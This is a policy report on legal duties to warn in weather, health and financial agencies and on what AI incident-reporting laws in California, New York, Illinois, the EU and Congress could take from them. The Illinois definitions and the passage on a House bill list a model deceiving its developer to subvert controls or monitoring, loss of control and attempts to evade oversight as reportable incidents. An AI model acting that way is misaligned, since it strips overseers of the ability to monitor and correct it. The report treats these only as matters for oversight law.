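# Legal duties to warn in weather, health and financial agencies, and what an AI warning law could take from them

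## What a legal duty to warn is and which agencies have one

A statutory warning duty requires a public body by law to issue a warning when certain conditions hold. Agencies have long worked under laws about warnings for storms, epidemics and financial crises, but artificial intelligence has no settled equivalent. Several governments now run institutes that test advanced AI models, and the older laws can help legislators decide whether these institutes should have to issue warnings, and to whom.

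### Warnings, forecasts, notifications and orders

A warning is a message to a particular addressee that a harm is coming or may come, sent early enough for the addressee to act. The addressee can be the whole public, a government or a single bank supervisor. A prediction of rain tomorrow and a high of twelve degrees, by contrast, is a forecast whether or not anybody needs to act on it. The U.S. Code's *Duties of Secretary of Commerce* (2024) lists "the forecasting of weather" and "the issue of storm warnings" as separate functions, in wording that Congress enacted in 1890.

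A notification is a report to an authority from somebody who knows of an event. The authority may or may not then warn anyone else. Under the International Health Regulations, the binding rules of the World Health Organization (WHO) on the spread of disease, a government that finds a potentially serious outbreak must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing it. WHO generally doesn't share the information with other governments until one of several conditions is met, such as WHO confirming international spread. A country can therefore notify WHO promptly and in full without its neighbours being told. California's and New York's incident-reporting rules for AI developers are also notification rules.

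Unlike an order, a warning does not bind its addressee. The European Union's regulation for the European Banking Authority, which coordinates bank supervision across the member states, provides for both in one article. The Authority can warn that a financial activity poses a serious threat, and firms may still continue the activity after the warning. In specified cases the Authority can also temporarily prohibit or restrict the activity, with a review at least every six months.

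That same regulation gives the Banking Authority a power to warn, since the Authority "may also issue warnings". *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which EU legislators adopted on the same day, 24 November 2010, gives the European Systemic Risk Board a duty to warn. The Board, a committee made up largely of central bankers and supervisors, "shall provide warnings" when it identifies significant risks to financial stability. It would breach its founding law if it identified such a risk and did not warn, whereas the Authority would only have left a power unused.

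In practice the two differ less than you would expect from the verbs. The Board's duty begins only when the Board itself finds a risk significant, so members who would rather not warn can hesitate to make that finding. The duty still matters, because once the members agree that a risk is significant, they can no longer choose whether to warn, only what to put in the warning and whether to publish it.

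### From observation to action

Every warning goes through the same steps, and a failure at any step wastes the work done at the others. Someone observes signs of trouble. Analysts assess what the signs mean, and a person or committee decides whether they justify a warning. The agency then issues the warning, and the addressees receive it, meaning that it reaches them and they understand it. Finally, the addressees act on it or fail to.

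In the 2022 mpox outbreak, eleven weeks passed between the notification to WHO and the formal alert, and assessment and decision took up nearly all of that time. *Current practice in implementing the IHR provisions*, a set of slides by Dolea, the head of the WHO unit that administers the Regulations, lists the dates. The United Kingdom notified WHO on 7 May that the disease had spread there from Nigeria. WHO's Director-General convened a committee of outside experts, which advised on 23 June that the outbreak was not an international emergency. The committee met again on 21 July but could not agree, and the Director-General declared an emergency on 23 July without a consensus from the experts. WHO had published guidance on mpox in the meantime, which the committee thought adequate in June.

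A law can impose duties at any link, and the existing laws between them cover all six:

- **Observe.** The Health Regulations oblige every government to build and maintain the capacity to detect outbreaks. The American weather statute charges the Secretary of Commerce with taking meteorological observations.
- **Assess.** Governments must run each health event through a decision instrument, a fixed set of questions whose answers settle whether they have to notify WHO.
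- **Decide.** The Director-General "shall determine" whether an event is an international emergency. The law requires an answer and leaves open which one.
- **Issue.** The Systemic Risk Board must provide a warning once it has identified a significant risk.
- **Receive.** Each government must keep an office that WHO can reach at any hour.
- **Act.** A body that receives a recommendation from the Systemic Risk Board must report what it did about it or justify doing nothing. The rule covers recommendations only, so a bare warning obliges its addressee to do nothing at all.

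The last two links are the hardest to secure by law. Legislators can require a local council to prepare for flood warnings, but they can hardly require a householder to read one, and a government that needs people to leave their homes has to order them to evacuate. Governments are not much easier to bind. The Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments* (2024), a briefing for members of the US Congress, notes that the Regulations give WHO no authority to enforce them, and that an emergency declaration does not by itself restrict travel or impose quarantine.

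### Three families of agency

National weather services monitor the atmosphere, rivers and coasts. In the United States, the governing text is still the act of October 1890, which moved the weather service from the Army's Signal Corps to a civilian bureau. Its wording suggests that commercial interests wanted it, since it provides for weather and flood signals "for the benefit of agriculture, commerce, and navigation", for frost and cold-wave signals, and for reports of temperature and rainfall for "the cotton interests". It does not mention the protection of life, which now comes first in the National Weather Service's mission. The Congressional Research Service's *Role of the National Weather Service and Selected Legislation* (2016) counts 122 local forecast offices, each typically responsible for 20 to 50 counties and staffed by forecasters who know the area. These offices issue local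 advisories, warnings and short-term forecasts based on data from radar, satellites and ground stations.

The 1890 act may not create a duty to warn in the strict sense, because it seems to impose a duty to run a warning service more than a duty to warn of any particular storm. It puts the Secretary of Commerce in charge of storm warnings but sets no conditions under which the Secretary must issue one, and the Congressional Research Service describes the Weather Service as holding its authority "at the discretion of" the Secretary.

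Health bodies watch for outbreaks that could cross borders. The Health Regulations of 1969 covered six diseases (cholera, plague, yellow fever, smallpox, relapsing fever and typhus) and relied on quarantine and similar controls. They did not cover SARS, a new disease, when it emerged in 2003. Governments rewrote the Regulations in 2005 to cover any event that might spread disease internationally, whatever its cause. Under the revised text, national health authorities detect and assess events and notify WHO, which also gathers information from other sources. Only WHO's Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). By Dolea's count, Directors-General had convened expert committees on ten events by mid-2023 and declared seven of them emergencies, including the 2009 influenza pandemic, Zika and COVID-19.

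A PHEIC is a public statement accompanied by temporary recommendations, which are non-binding advice to governments on matters such as surveillance and travel. People are already ill when WHO issues one, so it warns of the disease spreading to places it has not yet reached. Until September 2025 the alert had only one level. Amendments that took effect that month added a higher one, the pandemic emergency, for a communicable disease that is overwhelming health systems in several countries or is at high risk of doing so. WHO declared a PHEIC on 17 May 2026 over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. In August, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), the Director-General found that the Congolese epidemic still met the criteria for a PHEIC but not those for a pandemic emergency.

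Such an alert affects ordinary citizens mostly through their own governments. After the COVID-19 declaration, for example, the US health secretary declared a nationwide public health emergency.

Financial stability bodies are the newest of these agencies. Before 2008, supervisors mostly looked at one bank at a time, but the financial crisis showed how losses could spread between institutions that had each seemed sound. Legislators responded by creating committees to monitor the whole financial system. In 2010, the European Union created the Systemic Risk Board and Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of federal regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. In 2012, the British Parliament legislated for the Financial Policy Committee inside the Bank of England. These bodies look for systemic risk, which the European Union defines as a risk of disruption in the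 financial system that could have serious negative consequences for the real economy and the internal market.

Unlike a storm alert, which goes to the public, a warning from the Systemic Risk Board is a written document addressed to the Union, member states or supervisory authorities, and savers may never see it. The Board can keep a warning confidential, which is useful because a public statement that banks are weak can start the run it was meant to prevent. For the gravest cases, the regulation provides for a separate confidential warning to the Council, where the member states' ministers meet. The regulation also instructs the Board to develop a colour code for levels of risk, similar to those used by weather services.

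The American and British committees communicate mainly through reports, which the American committee publishes yearly and the British committee twice a year. These reports contain many warnings in the everyday sense. But they come out on a fixed schedule, whether or not the danger has grown since the last report, and readers have to work out which paragraphs are alarming.

### The Met Office, which warns without a duty

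The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, warns the public more often and more visibly than most public bodies, but no law obliges it to. The Met Office (2026) traces its National Severe Weather Warning Service to 1988, the year after the Great Storm of October 1987. The service now covers eight types of weather up to seven days ahead (Clements, 2025, *Met Office Weather Warnings*), and since 2011 it has graded its warnings by expected impact on a colour-coded risk matrix.

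The framework document that the Met Office (2025) agreed with its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists the agency's main legal duties, which do not include a duty under domestic statute to warn people on land. A 1996 order gives the Met Office the purpose of providing meteorological services to the department and other customers. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires it to cooperate and share information with other emergency responders. Regulations made under that act come closest to a duty to warn, but they bind those other responders, who must have regard to the Met Office's arrangements for warning the public. The only firm obligation to issue warnings comes from a treaty, the Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, and it protects shipping.

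The Met Office issues warnings on land under an agreement. A customer group of public-sector users, with an independent chair, acts as the formal buyer of the Public Weather Service, helps define what the Met Office must deliver, and monitors delivery. Because the Met Office is not legally separate from its department, this arrangement is probably closer to an internal commitment than to a contract that a court would enforce.

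None of this seems to have made the Met Office reluctant to warn. Custom, funding and professional pride can apparently substitute for a statute, at least when nobody in government gains from silence about an approaching storm. A legal duty matters more when someone in government would gain from withholding a warning.

### AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests and studies advanced AI models. Britain set up the first in November 2023 and has since renamed it the AI Security Institute. The American counterpart is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These institutes test, for instance, whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Developers have given them access to some models before release, under voluntary arrangements.

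Such an institute does the observing and assessing in the chain, and the question is whether a law should also require it to decide on warnings and issue them. One reason for a duty is that the institute could be the only body outside the company to have seen that a model is dangerous. Another is that it faces different pressures from a weather service. It needs the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model, and it answers to a government that may be courting AI investment, so both the institute and the government have something to lose from a public warning.

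One argument against a legal duty to warn is that developers who let testers in voluntarily could stop doing so if every bad result might become a public alarm. The institute would then see less and have less to warn about. Another is that the evidence behind its warnings would be harder to check. Forecasters can compare thousands of past warnings with the weather that followed, but an institute that finds a dangerous capability in a laboratory test has far fewer real events from which to judge how often such findings lead to harm.

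## What AI law requires today

The AI laws of California, New York, Illinois and the European Union put most of their firm duties on companies, which must report certain incidents to a government office. In the three states, the office must review the report. None of the rules for the most capable models appears to require anyone to warn the public, and an office that learns of a dangerous model usually does not have to tell anyone. Bills pending in Congress would go somewhat further, mostly by requiring officials to notify other officials.

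### California's path from developer to archive

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it to the Office of Emergency Services, the agency that coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. The reporting section, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, provides for a short form with the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a plain description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model.

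The Office "shall review" each report from a developer, but the section sets no deadline for the review and does not specify what it must determine. Afterwards the Office or the state's Attorney General "may transmit" the report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. The list does not include the public or other developers whose models might have the same fault. Officials who transmit a report must "strongly consider" risks related to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Public safety could be a reason to share a report or to keep it secret, but the other risks mostly favour caution.

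The law exempts these reports from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and citizens cannot get them through a public records request. Every year from 1 January 2027, the Office must send the Legislature and the Governor a report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

Suppose a company discovers on 1 March 2027 that someone stole its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and used them in an attack that injured people. If the danger has passed, the company has until 16 March to report. The Office reads the report and may take no further action. It doesn't have to write anything about the attack until January 2028, when it must include the theft in a total.

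If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has only 24 hours to disclose it. The developer must work out which "authority" suits the incident, such as a police force or a public safety agency. SB 53 gives that authority no instructions, including any to review the disclosure or inform the Office of Emergency Services. The most urgent information may therefore go to a duty officer who has never heard of the law, and the specialists may not receive it until the ordinary report arrives.

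The law's purpose explains some of this. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, describes that purpose as generating evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. A confidential archive can do that reasonably well. The study lists the triage of incident information among the choices California still faces. For warnings, this may be the most important choice, because an office that reads reports in order of arrival could take too long to reach one that calls for a warning.

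### New York and Illinois

Two more states have copied the design with shorter deadlines. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models. The audits do not begin until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

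The table shows how each of the three laws handles a report. The New York column relies on a close restatement of the act by IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance. The Illinois column relies on the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
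| Ordinary report due | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours after reasonable belief |
| Report of imminent risk to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Recipient of ordinary report | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
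| Recipient must | Review it | Review it | Review it |
| Recipient may | Send it to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or state agencies | Send it to other governmental bodies | Send it to the legislature, the Governor, the federal government or state agencies |
| Annual report | From 2027 | From 2028 | From 2029 |

When the reporting deadline starts to run matters nearly as much as how long it is. In California, it runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so a company still debating whether an event qualifies can say it hasn't discovered one yet. In New York and Illinois, it runs from when the company knows enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which makes a long internal debate riskier.

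New York also comes closest to setting out when its officials should speak. The office has discretion over whether to pass a report on, but the factors it can weigh include the severity of the incident, potential ongoing risks and the need to coordinate with other agencies. These are mostly reasons to share. The office "may consider" trade secrets and security, whereas officials in Illinois, which uses California's wording, "shall strongly consider" them. A drafter who wants to keep discretion while encouraging officials to warn could start from New York's list.

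All three laws let a developer comply by following a designated federal reporting standard, if there is one at least as strict. New York requires a developer that does this to send the state a copy of each federal report when it files the report. California and Illinois can accept a federal standard that doesn't require developers to send the state anything, so their offices might have no reports to review.

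The penalties also apply to companies. In New York and Illinois, a large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for a later violation. Neither law provides a penalty for an office that leaves a report unread, and neither gives private citizens a right to sue over violations.

### Incidents that have already done harm

These reports are less useful for warnings than the short deadlines suggest, because most of the events that trigger them involve harm that has already happened. The Illinois act defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

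- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

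A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

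Under this definition, only deception can count as a critical safety incident before any harm has been done. If thieves steal the weights but have not yet used them, the developer has no incident to report, although that is probably when a warning would do most good. The same is true if a model gives competent help with a biological weapon in a laboratory test. The 24-hour rule doesn't cover these cases either, because it applies only to critical safety incidents.

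Some earlier information does reach the state, but more slowly. In New York and Illinois, large developers must send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries could show a danger building up. But they come on a schedule, like central banks' financial stability reports, and officials have no duty to take any particular action if one is alarming.

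### The European Union's qualified alert

The European Union also requires companies to report, and it empowers outside experts to raise an alarm. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. "Systemic risk" here means large-scale harm from very capable models, not risk to banks. Providers must report "without undue delay", which leaves room for argument about whether they have days or weeks.

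Under *Article 90* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, a scientific panel of independent experts who advise the AI Office may send the Office a qualified alert. The panel may do so if it has reason to suspect that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that it meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. The second kind of alert may mean only that a model is capable enough to fall under the stricter rules and that its provider has not been treating it that way.

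An alert must name a contact at the provider, describe the relevant facts and explain why the panel is raising the matter. The panel can add information that it gathered on its own initiative. The Commission, acting through the AI Office, "may exercise" its powers to assess the matter once it has informed the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives.

The panel's power to alert the AI Office is the closest equivalent in current AI law to the warnings of the European Systemic Risk Board. It is easier to use in one respect, because the panel needs only a reason to suspect a significant risk, whereas the Board must identify one before it warns. This lower threshold suits AI, where proof tends to arrive late. Otherwise the AI Act is weaker. The panel "may" issue an alert, while the Board "shall" warn, so panel members can agree that a model is dangerous and still choose not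 to report it. The article provides for alerts only to the AI Office, and it does not require anyone to publish them or to explain why one led to no action.

The panel has had little time to use the power. It held its second regular meeting, and its first in person, on 23 November 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). No qualified alert seems to be on the public record, though the panel may have issued one that was not published. The Commission can act without an alert, and it has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to demand access to frontier models, and it has an evaluation unit of 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

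### Bills before Congress

American federal law does not yet have a counterpart to these reporting rules. The most developed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and developers would have to report critical safety incidents to that official within 72 hours. The bill's definition of these incidents drops the requirement of injury, so the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control over a model would count as soon as it happened. The Under Secretary would have to review every developer's report and send Congress and the President an anonymised summary each year.

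The bill would also require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier, an outside organisation that assesses whether their precautions are adequate. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. This is close to a statutory warning duty, because it sets a condition, a deadline and a recipient. However, it binds a private organisation, and the warning goes to only one cabinet member.

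The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model by emergency order, starting with a provisional order of at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and be renewable. The Secretary would have to send a copy of either order to four congressional committees within three days of issuing it. The Secretary would also have to publish every final order, with redactions for matters such as trade secrets and national security, so the public could learn from the government that a particular model is dangerous. But a Secretary who received a verifier's referral and did nothing would owe the public no explanation, and a provisional order that lapsed could stay unpublished.

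Under the bill, a developer would have to publish a redacted copy of each regular assessment, which its verifier would write at least every six months. If the verifier later concluded that a favourable assessment was no longer valid, it would have seven days to file a supplemental report with the Under Secretary and the developer. State attorneys general could opt in to receive these supplemental reports, but the developer would not have to publish them. Readers could therefore be relying on a favourable assessment that the verifier no longer considered valid. A one-line amendment could fix this by extending the publication duty to supplemental reports.

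The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), another House bill from Representative Moran, comes closer to requiring the government to warn. Developers would have seven days to report, and less time for imminent dangers. The wide list of reportable matters includes capabilities that could materially help someone build a biological weapon, attempts by a model to evade human oversight, and near misses where only luck prevented harm. When a report presents an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, the Secretary of Commerce "shall inform" ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving it.

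This provision has the parts of a statutory warning duty: a public official, a condition and a deadline. Its weakness is that the reports would go to committee chairs, who can hold hearings or draft laws but cannot patch a hospital's computers or guard a laboratory's supplies. A separate clause would allow, but not require, the Secretary to share the information with agencies that can do such things. The bill would also exempt the reports from disclosure under freedom of information law.

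Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report imminent risks to it within 72 hours, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The 72 hours would start when the evaluator completes its assessment, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), so an evaluator who noticed the danger in the first week of a three-month assessment could apparently wait until the end to report it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours would start when the verifier determined that the risk existed.

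Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the judge would decide every question without deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. A public warning might be the department's fastest option while the case was under way, but none of these accounts mentions a duty to issue one. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the draft's wording on which state laws the bill would override.

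The FRONTIER Act would also override state laws. One clause would bar states from imposing their own reporting duties on developers, and the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois acts as targets. None of this is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to committee on 23 July. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

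### The testing institutes and the voluntary commitments

The institutes that test frontier models have no part in most of these arrangements. Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is also the Met Office's parent department, and appears to have no statute of its own. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A draft federal law known as GAAIA would establish the Center in law, move it out of NIST and authorise $100 million a year for it, according to LawAI, a legal research group. The Center would then run the systems for incident reporting and independent verification. For now, neither institute appears to have a statutory duty to warn anyone.

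Under the state laws, the people who receive reports are also separate from the people who test models. A developer in California reports to an emergency agency, which may forward the report to the federal government but doesn't have to. The American institute could therefore find a worrying capability in a model without knowing that the model had already caused an incident, and the emergency agency might not know about the test. A warning law would need to send reports to the institute or require the agency that receives them to consult it.

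The voluntary commitments of autumn 2026 create no legal duty to warn, since no court could enforce them. Six of the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September have agreed under it to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November, comes closer to a promise to warn because it provides for shared alerts about serious incidents. However, it sets no deadline for these alerts, and neither the United States nor China has signed it.

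## Writing the duty: must or may, who decides, and who else may warn

Most AI laws provide only for notification, so a drafter who wants a public body to warn has to look to other statutes for wording. Some of those statutes put an official in charge of warnings or list warnings among an agency's tasks, while others require warnings or merely permit them. Some of these forms leave an agency much more room to stay silent than others do.

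### What the weather statutes require

Under the American act of 1890, the Secretary of Commerce "shall have charge of" issuing storm warnings. A Secretary who shut down the warning service would probably break the law, but one whose forecasters missed a tornado would not. According to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, a departmental order delegates the work to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the National Weather Service. The statute still names only the Secretary, a politician in the President's cabinet.

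Congress has protected the local forecast offices more firmly than the warnings they issue. Under a 1992 act, the Secretary may not close, consolidate, automate or relocate an office without certifying that this will cause no "degradation of service", which covers any decrease in the quality and type of weather services the public in that area receives. The act does not prevent the Secretary from contradicting what the office tells the public.

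Section 4 of the German Weather Service Act begins "tasks of the German Weather Service are" and lists issuing official warnings third. *DWD Gesetzentwurf* (2017), a draft of an earlier amendment, places it after meteorological services for the public and for customers, and the protection of air traffic, shipping and important infrastructure. The Act's wording is somewhere between a duty and a power, because the service can't drop the task, but no sentence requires it to warn when a given condition is met.

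The wording also limits what the service may do. In June 2015 the German Weather Service launched a free app without advertising that gave users both warnings and ordinary weather information. A private company with a competing app sued, arguing that a state-funded rival could at most give away official warnings. Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, agreed in *WarnWetter-App* (2020). The service may warn the public free of charge about weather that could endanger public safety, or about impending events with a high potential for damage, but it may not give out general weather information for free when there is no such danger. The court held that the agency was acting as a business when it went beyond its statutory task, and had to obey competition law.

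Parliament amended section 4 four years later. The *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des DWD-Gesetzes sowie zur Änderung handelsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2024) replaced the "issue" of warnings with their "preparation, issue and dissemination" and added that official warnings include whatever information the public needs to understand them. After the app ruling, that addition probably lets the service give away more of the context around a warning, such as a map of where the rain is heading. Without such a provision, an agency with a duty to warn and no clear right to explain could end up publishing alerts that few people can interpret.

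Japan's Meteorological Service Act is much more exact. Under Article 13 of Japanese Law Translation's *気象業務法* (1952), the Japanese text with amendments up to 2025, the Japan Meteorological Agency must issue forecasts and warnings for general use covering weather, earthquake shaking and other ground phenomena, tsunamis, storm surges, waves and floods. It may issue them for other hazards involving water. Under the next article, the agency must serve aircraft and ships, and may serve railways and electricity companies. Cabinet orders fill in the details, but the agency cannot choose whether to provide a public warning service for the listed hazards.

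The act also defines a warning as a forecast cautioning people that a serious disaster may occur. It adds a second duty for the most extreme events, which is to issue an emergency warning, labelled as one, when a forecast meets the agency's criteria for an exceptional danger. An agency that writes its own criteria could set them so high that the duty hardly ever applies. Japanese law deals with this by requiring the agency to consult the prefectural governors, who must consult their mayors, and then to publish the criteria without delay, so that anyone can later check whether the forecast rain met them.

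One Japanese duty to warn is owed only to the Prime Minister. The agency's Director-General must report to the Prime Minister immediately after finding that a large earthquake may strike an area the government has designated for special precautions. A law can therefore make a warning compulsory without requiring it to be public.

### Who else may warn

Article 23 of the Japanese act forbids anyone except the agency to issue warnings of weather, ground phenomena, tsunamis, storm surges, waves or floods, unless a cabinet order makes an exception. Private firms need a permit to forecast. To get one, a firm must show that it has the staff and equipment for the work and can receive the agency's own warnings quickly. It must also have certified forecasters make its weather predictions. It may supply forecasts of eruptions, volcanic gas, landslides, tsunamis, storm surges and floods only to customers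 who have first been told what to bear in mind when using them. A firm with a permit can therefore publish a forecast of very heavy rain, but it may not warn the public that a serious disaster could follow.

Such a ban helps people by giving them one message in one vocabulary when they have little time to compare sources. It also stops companies from winning customers by being more alarming than the state. But it leaves everyone dependent on one agency to notice the danger. Japan reduces that risk by giving the agency good information. For emergency flood warnings, for example, the agency can demand data on river levels and damaged dykes from the ministry or governors in charge of the river, who must supply it.

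The internet has made Japan's forecasting rules harder to enforce. According to *気象業務法及び水防法の一部を改正する法律*, a summary of the 2025 amendments by Japan's land and transport ministry (MLIT), foreign companies had begun to offer improper forecasts for Japan. Foreign applicants for a permit must now name a representative or agent in the country. The authorities can also publish the names of people who forecast without a permit, so that users can avoid them. This is a mild sanction, but there may be little else a government can do about a website run from abroad.

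The World Meteorological Organization's *Register of Alerting Authorities* records no express provision giving Germany's weather service exclusive rights to issue forecasts or warnings. Several public bodies issue official warnings, each for its own hazard. The weather service warns of storms, the states are responsible for flood warnings, and local disaster authorities issue acute alerts through a federal system called MoWaS.

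The floods of July 2021, which killed more than 180 people in Germany, led the states to ask for a single place where the public could find information on natural hazards. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des DWD-Gesetzes* (2024), the federal government's bill, made the weather service the operator of a shared natural hazards portal, at a cost of about 2.5 million euros a year. State authorities enter their own flood information and remain responsible for it, so each judgement stays with the body that has the expertise. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the state governments, welcomed the portal but insisted that it must not duplicate or replace existing warning channels. The weakness of this arrangement is that the portal shows a state's entry as submitted, even if it is late or badly worded.

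In the United States, it is a federal crime to knowingly publish a counterfeit forecast or warning and falsely attribute it to the government's weather service (18 U.S.C. § 2074). The penalty is a fine or up to 90 days in prison. The statute does not cover private companies that issue warnings under their own names.

### The Systemic Risk Board must warn but can keep the warning secret

Storm warnings are useless unless people hear them, so weather statutes say little about secrecy. The law governing the European Systemic Risk Board covers secrecy at length. It requires the Board to warn but gives it wide discretion over whether to publish its warnings.

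Article 16, which contains the duty to warn, also requires the Board to send a confidential copy of each warning to the European Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the European supervisory authorities when it warns the addressee. The Board has to issue recommendations only "where appropriate", which gives it much more choice than it has over warnings.

Article 10 sets the votes. From the regulation's list of members, 37 people can vote:

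- the 27 national central bank governors, or in some countries a representative of another authority;
- the president and vice-president of the European Central Bank;
- one representative of the Commission;
- the chairs of the three European supervisory authorities;
- four chairs and vice-chairs of the Board's advisory committees.

Adopting a warning takes a simple majority of the members present, or 19 of 37 if everyone attends. Publishing it takes two-thirds of the votes cast, or 25 if everyone votes, so 13 members can keep a warning from the public when the other 24 want to publish it. Adopting a recommendation, which obliges its addressee to act or explain, also takes two-thirds.

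The attendance rules also let the Board warn governments quickly but require broad agreement before it warns anyone else. A vote normally requires two-thirds of the voting members to be present, which is 25 people. If fewer come, the Chair can call an extraordinary meeting where one-third is enough. With 13 members present at such a meeting, seven could adopt a warning. They could not publish it, because Article 18 always requires two-thirds attendance for a decision on publication.

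Before deciding whether to publish a warning, the Board must inform the Council, where national ministers meet, "sufficiently in advance so that it is able to react". If the Board decides to publish, it must also tell the addressees beforehand, and they have a right to publish a reply. If it decides not to publish, the addressees must keep the warning confidential.

The fear of bank runs explains much of this caution. But secrecy also weakens the warning, since the recipient of a bare warning has no duty to respond. The Czech National Bank's *ESRB Warnings and Recommendations* notes that the Board decides on publication case by case, "bearing in mind that disclosure can help foster compliance". A finance ministry may find it harder to ignore a published warning about its housing market than a confidential one.

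Secrecy also makes the duty hard to check. If the Board publishes nothing, an outsider can't tell whether it found no significant risk, found one and warned in confidence, or found one and broke the law by not warning. Its annual report includes only the warnings it has decided to make public. But the Chair holds confidential talks at least twice a year with the leaders of the responsible committee in the European Parliament, so a few elected politicians can ask about unpublished warnings.

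Article 7 protects the people who make these decisions from outside influence. Members must act solely in the interest of the Union as a whole and may not seek or take instructions from any government, Union institution or private body. Governments may not seek to influence them. No member may hold a post in the financial industry, and since a 2019 amendment, none may have a role in a member state's central government. The American weather statute, by contrast, puts a cabinet member in charge of the warnings.

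The Board's formal independence also has limits. The regulation does not bar governors from voting on a warning about their own country, even if the warning implies that their own institution was too relaxed. Ministers can't sit on the Board, but they hear of a proposed publication before the public does, which gives them time to object.

### A deadline and a fallback warner: lead in Flint's water

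In Flint, Michigan, several authorities could have warned residents about lead in their drinking water, but for some 17 months none did. In April 2014 the city, then under a state-appointed emergency manager, switched its water supply from Detroit's system to the Flint River. State officials did not require the city to add chemicals that stop water from corroding pipes, and lead from old pipes got into the supply. In February 2015 a sample from one family's tap contained 104 parts per billion of lead. The federal action level, above which a water system has to take further steps, was 15.

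By June 2015 a specialist in the regional office of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had described the problem in an internal memo. The EPA had the power to issue an emergency order, but the regional office believed that the state's actions prevented it from doing so. Outsiders gave residents the clearest warnings that September. Engineers from Virginia Tech reported high lead levels in Flint's homes, and a local paediatrician, Mona Hanna-Attisha, showed that the share of young children with elevated lead in their blood had risen. State officials at first disputed the findings. The city went back to Detroit's water in October, and the EPA issued its emergency order in January 2016. The agency's inspector general later concluded that the EPA had enough authority and information to issue the order seven months earlier.

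A water system exceeds the action level when more than a tenth of the sampled taps are above it. Flint's official results for the first half of 2015 were under the level only because the state had the city leave out two high readings.

Congress responded in December 2016 with a section of the Water Infrastructure Improvements for the Nation Act that requires a water system to tell its customers within 24 hours of learning that it has exceeded the lead action level in a way that could seriously harm health after short exposure. Under the older rule, a system had 60 days to send out information about lead. If neither the system nor the state issues the notice, the EPA must do so within 24 hours of being notified.

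A second route deals with test results from individual homes, which is how the Flint crisis came to light. It applies when the EPA obtains such results from someone other than the state or the water system:

1. The EPA must forward the data to the water system and the state.
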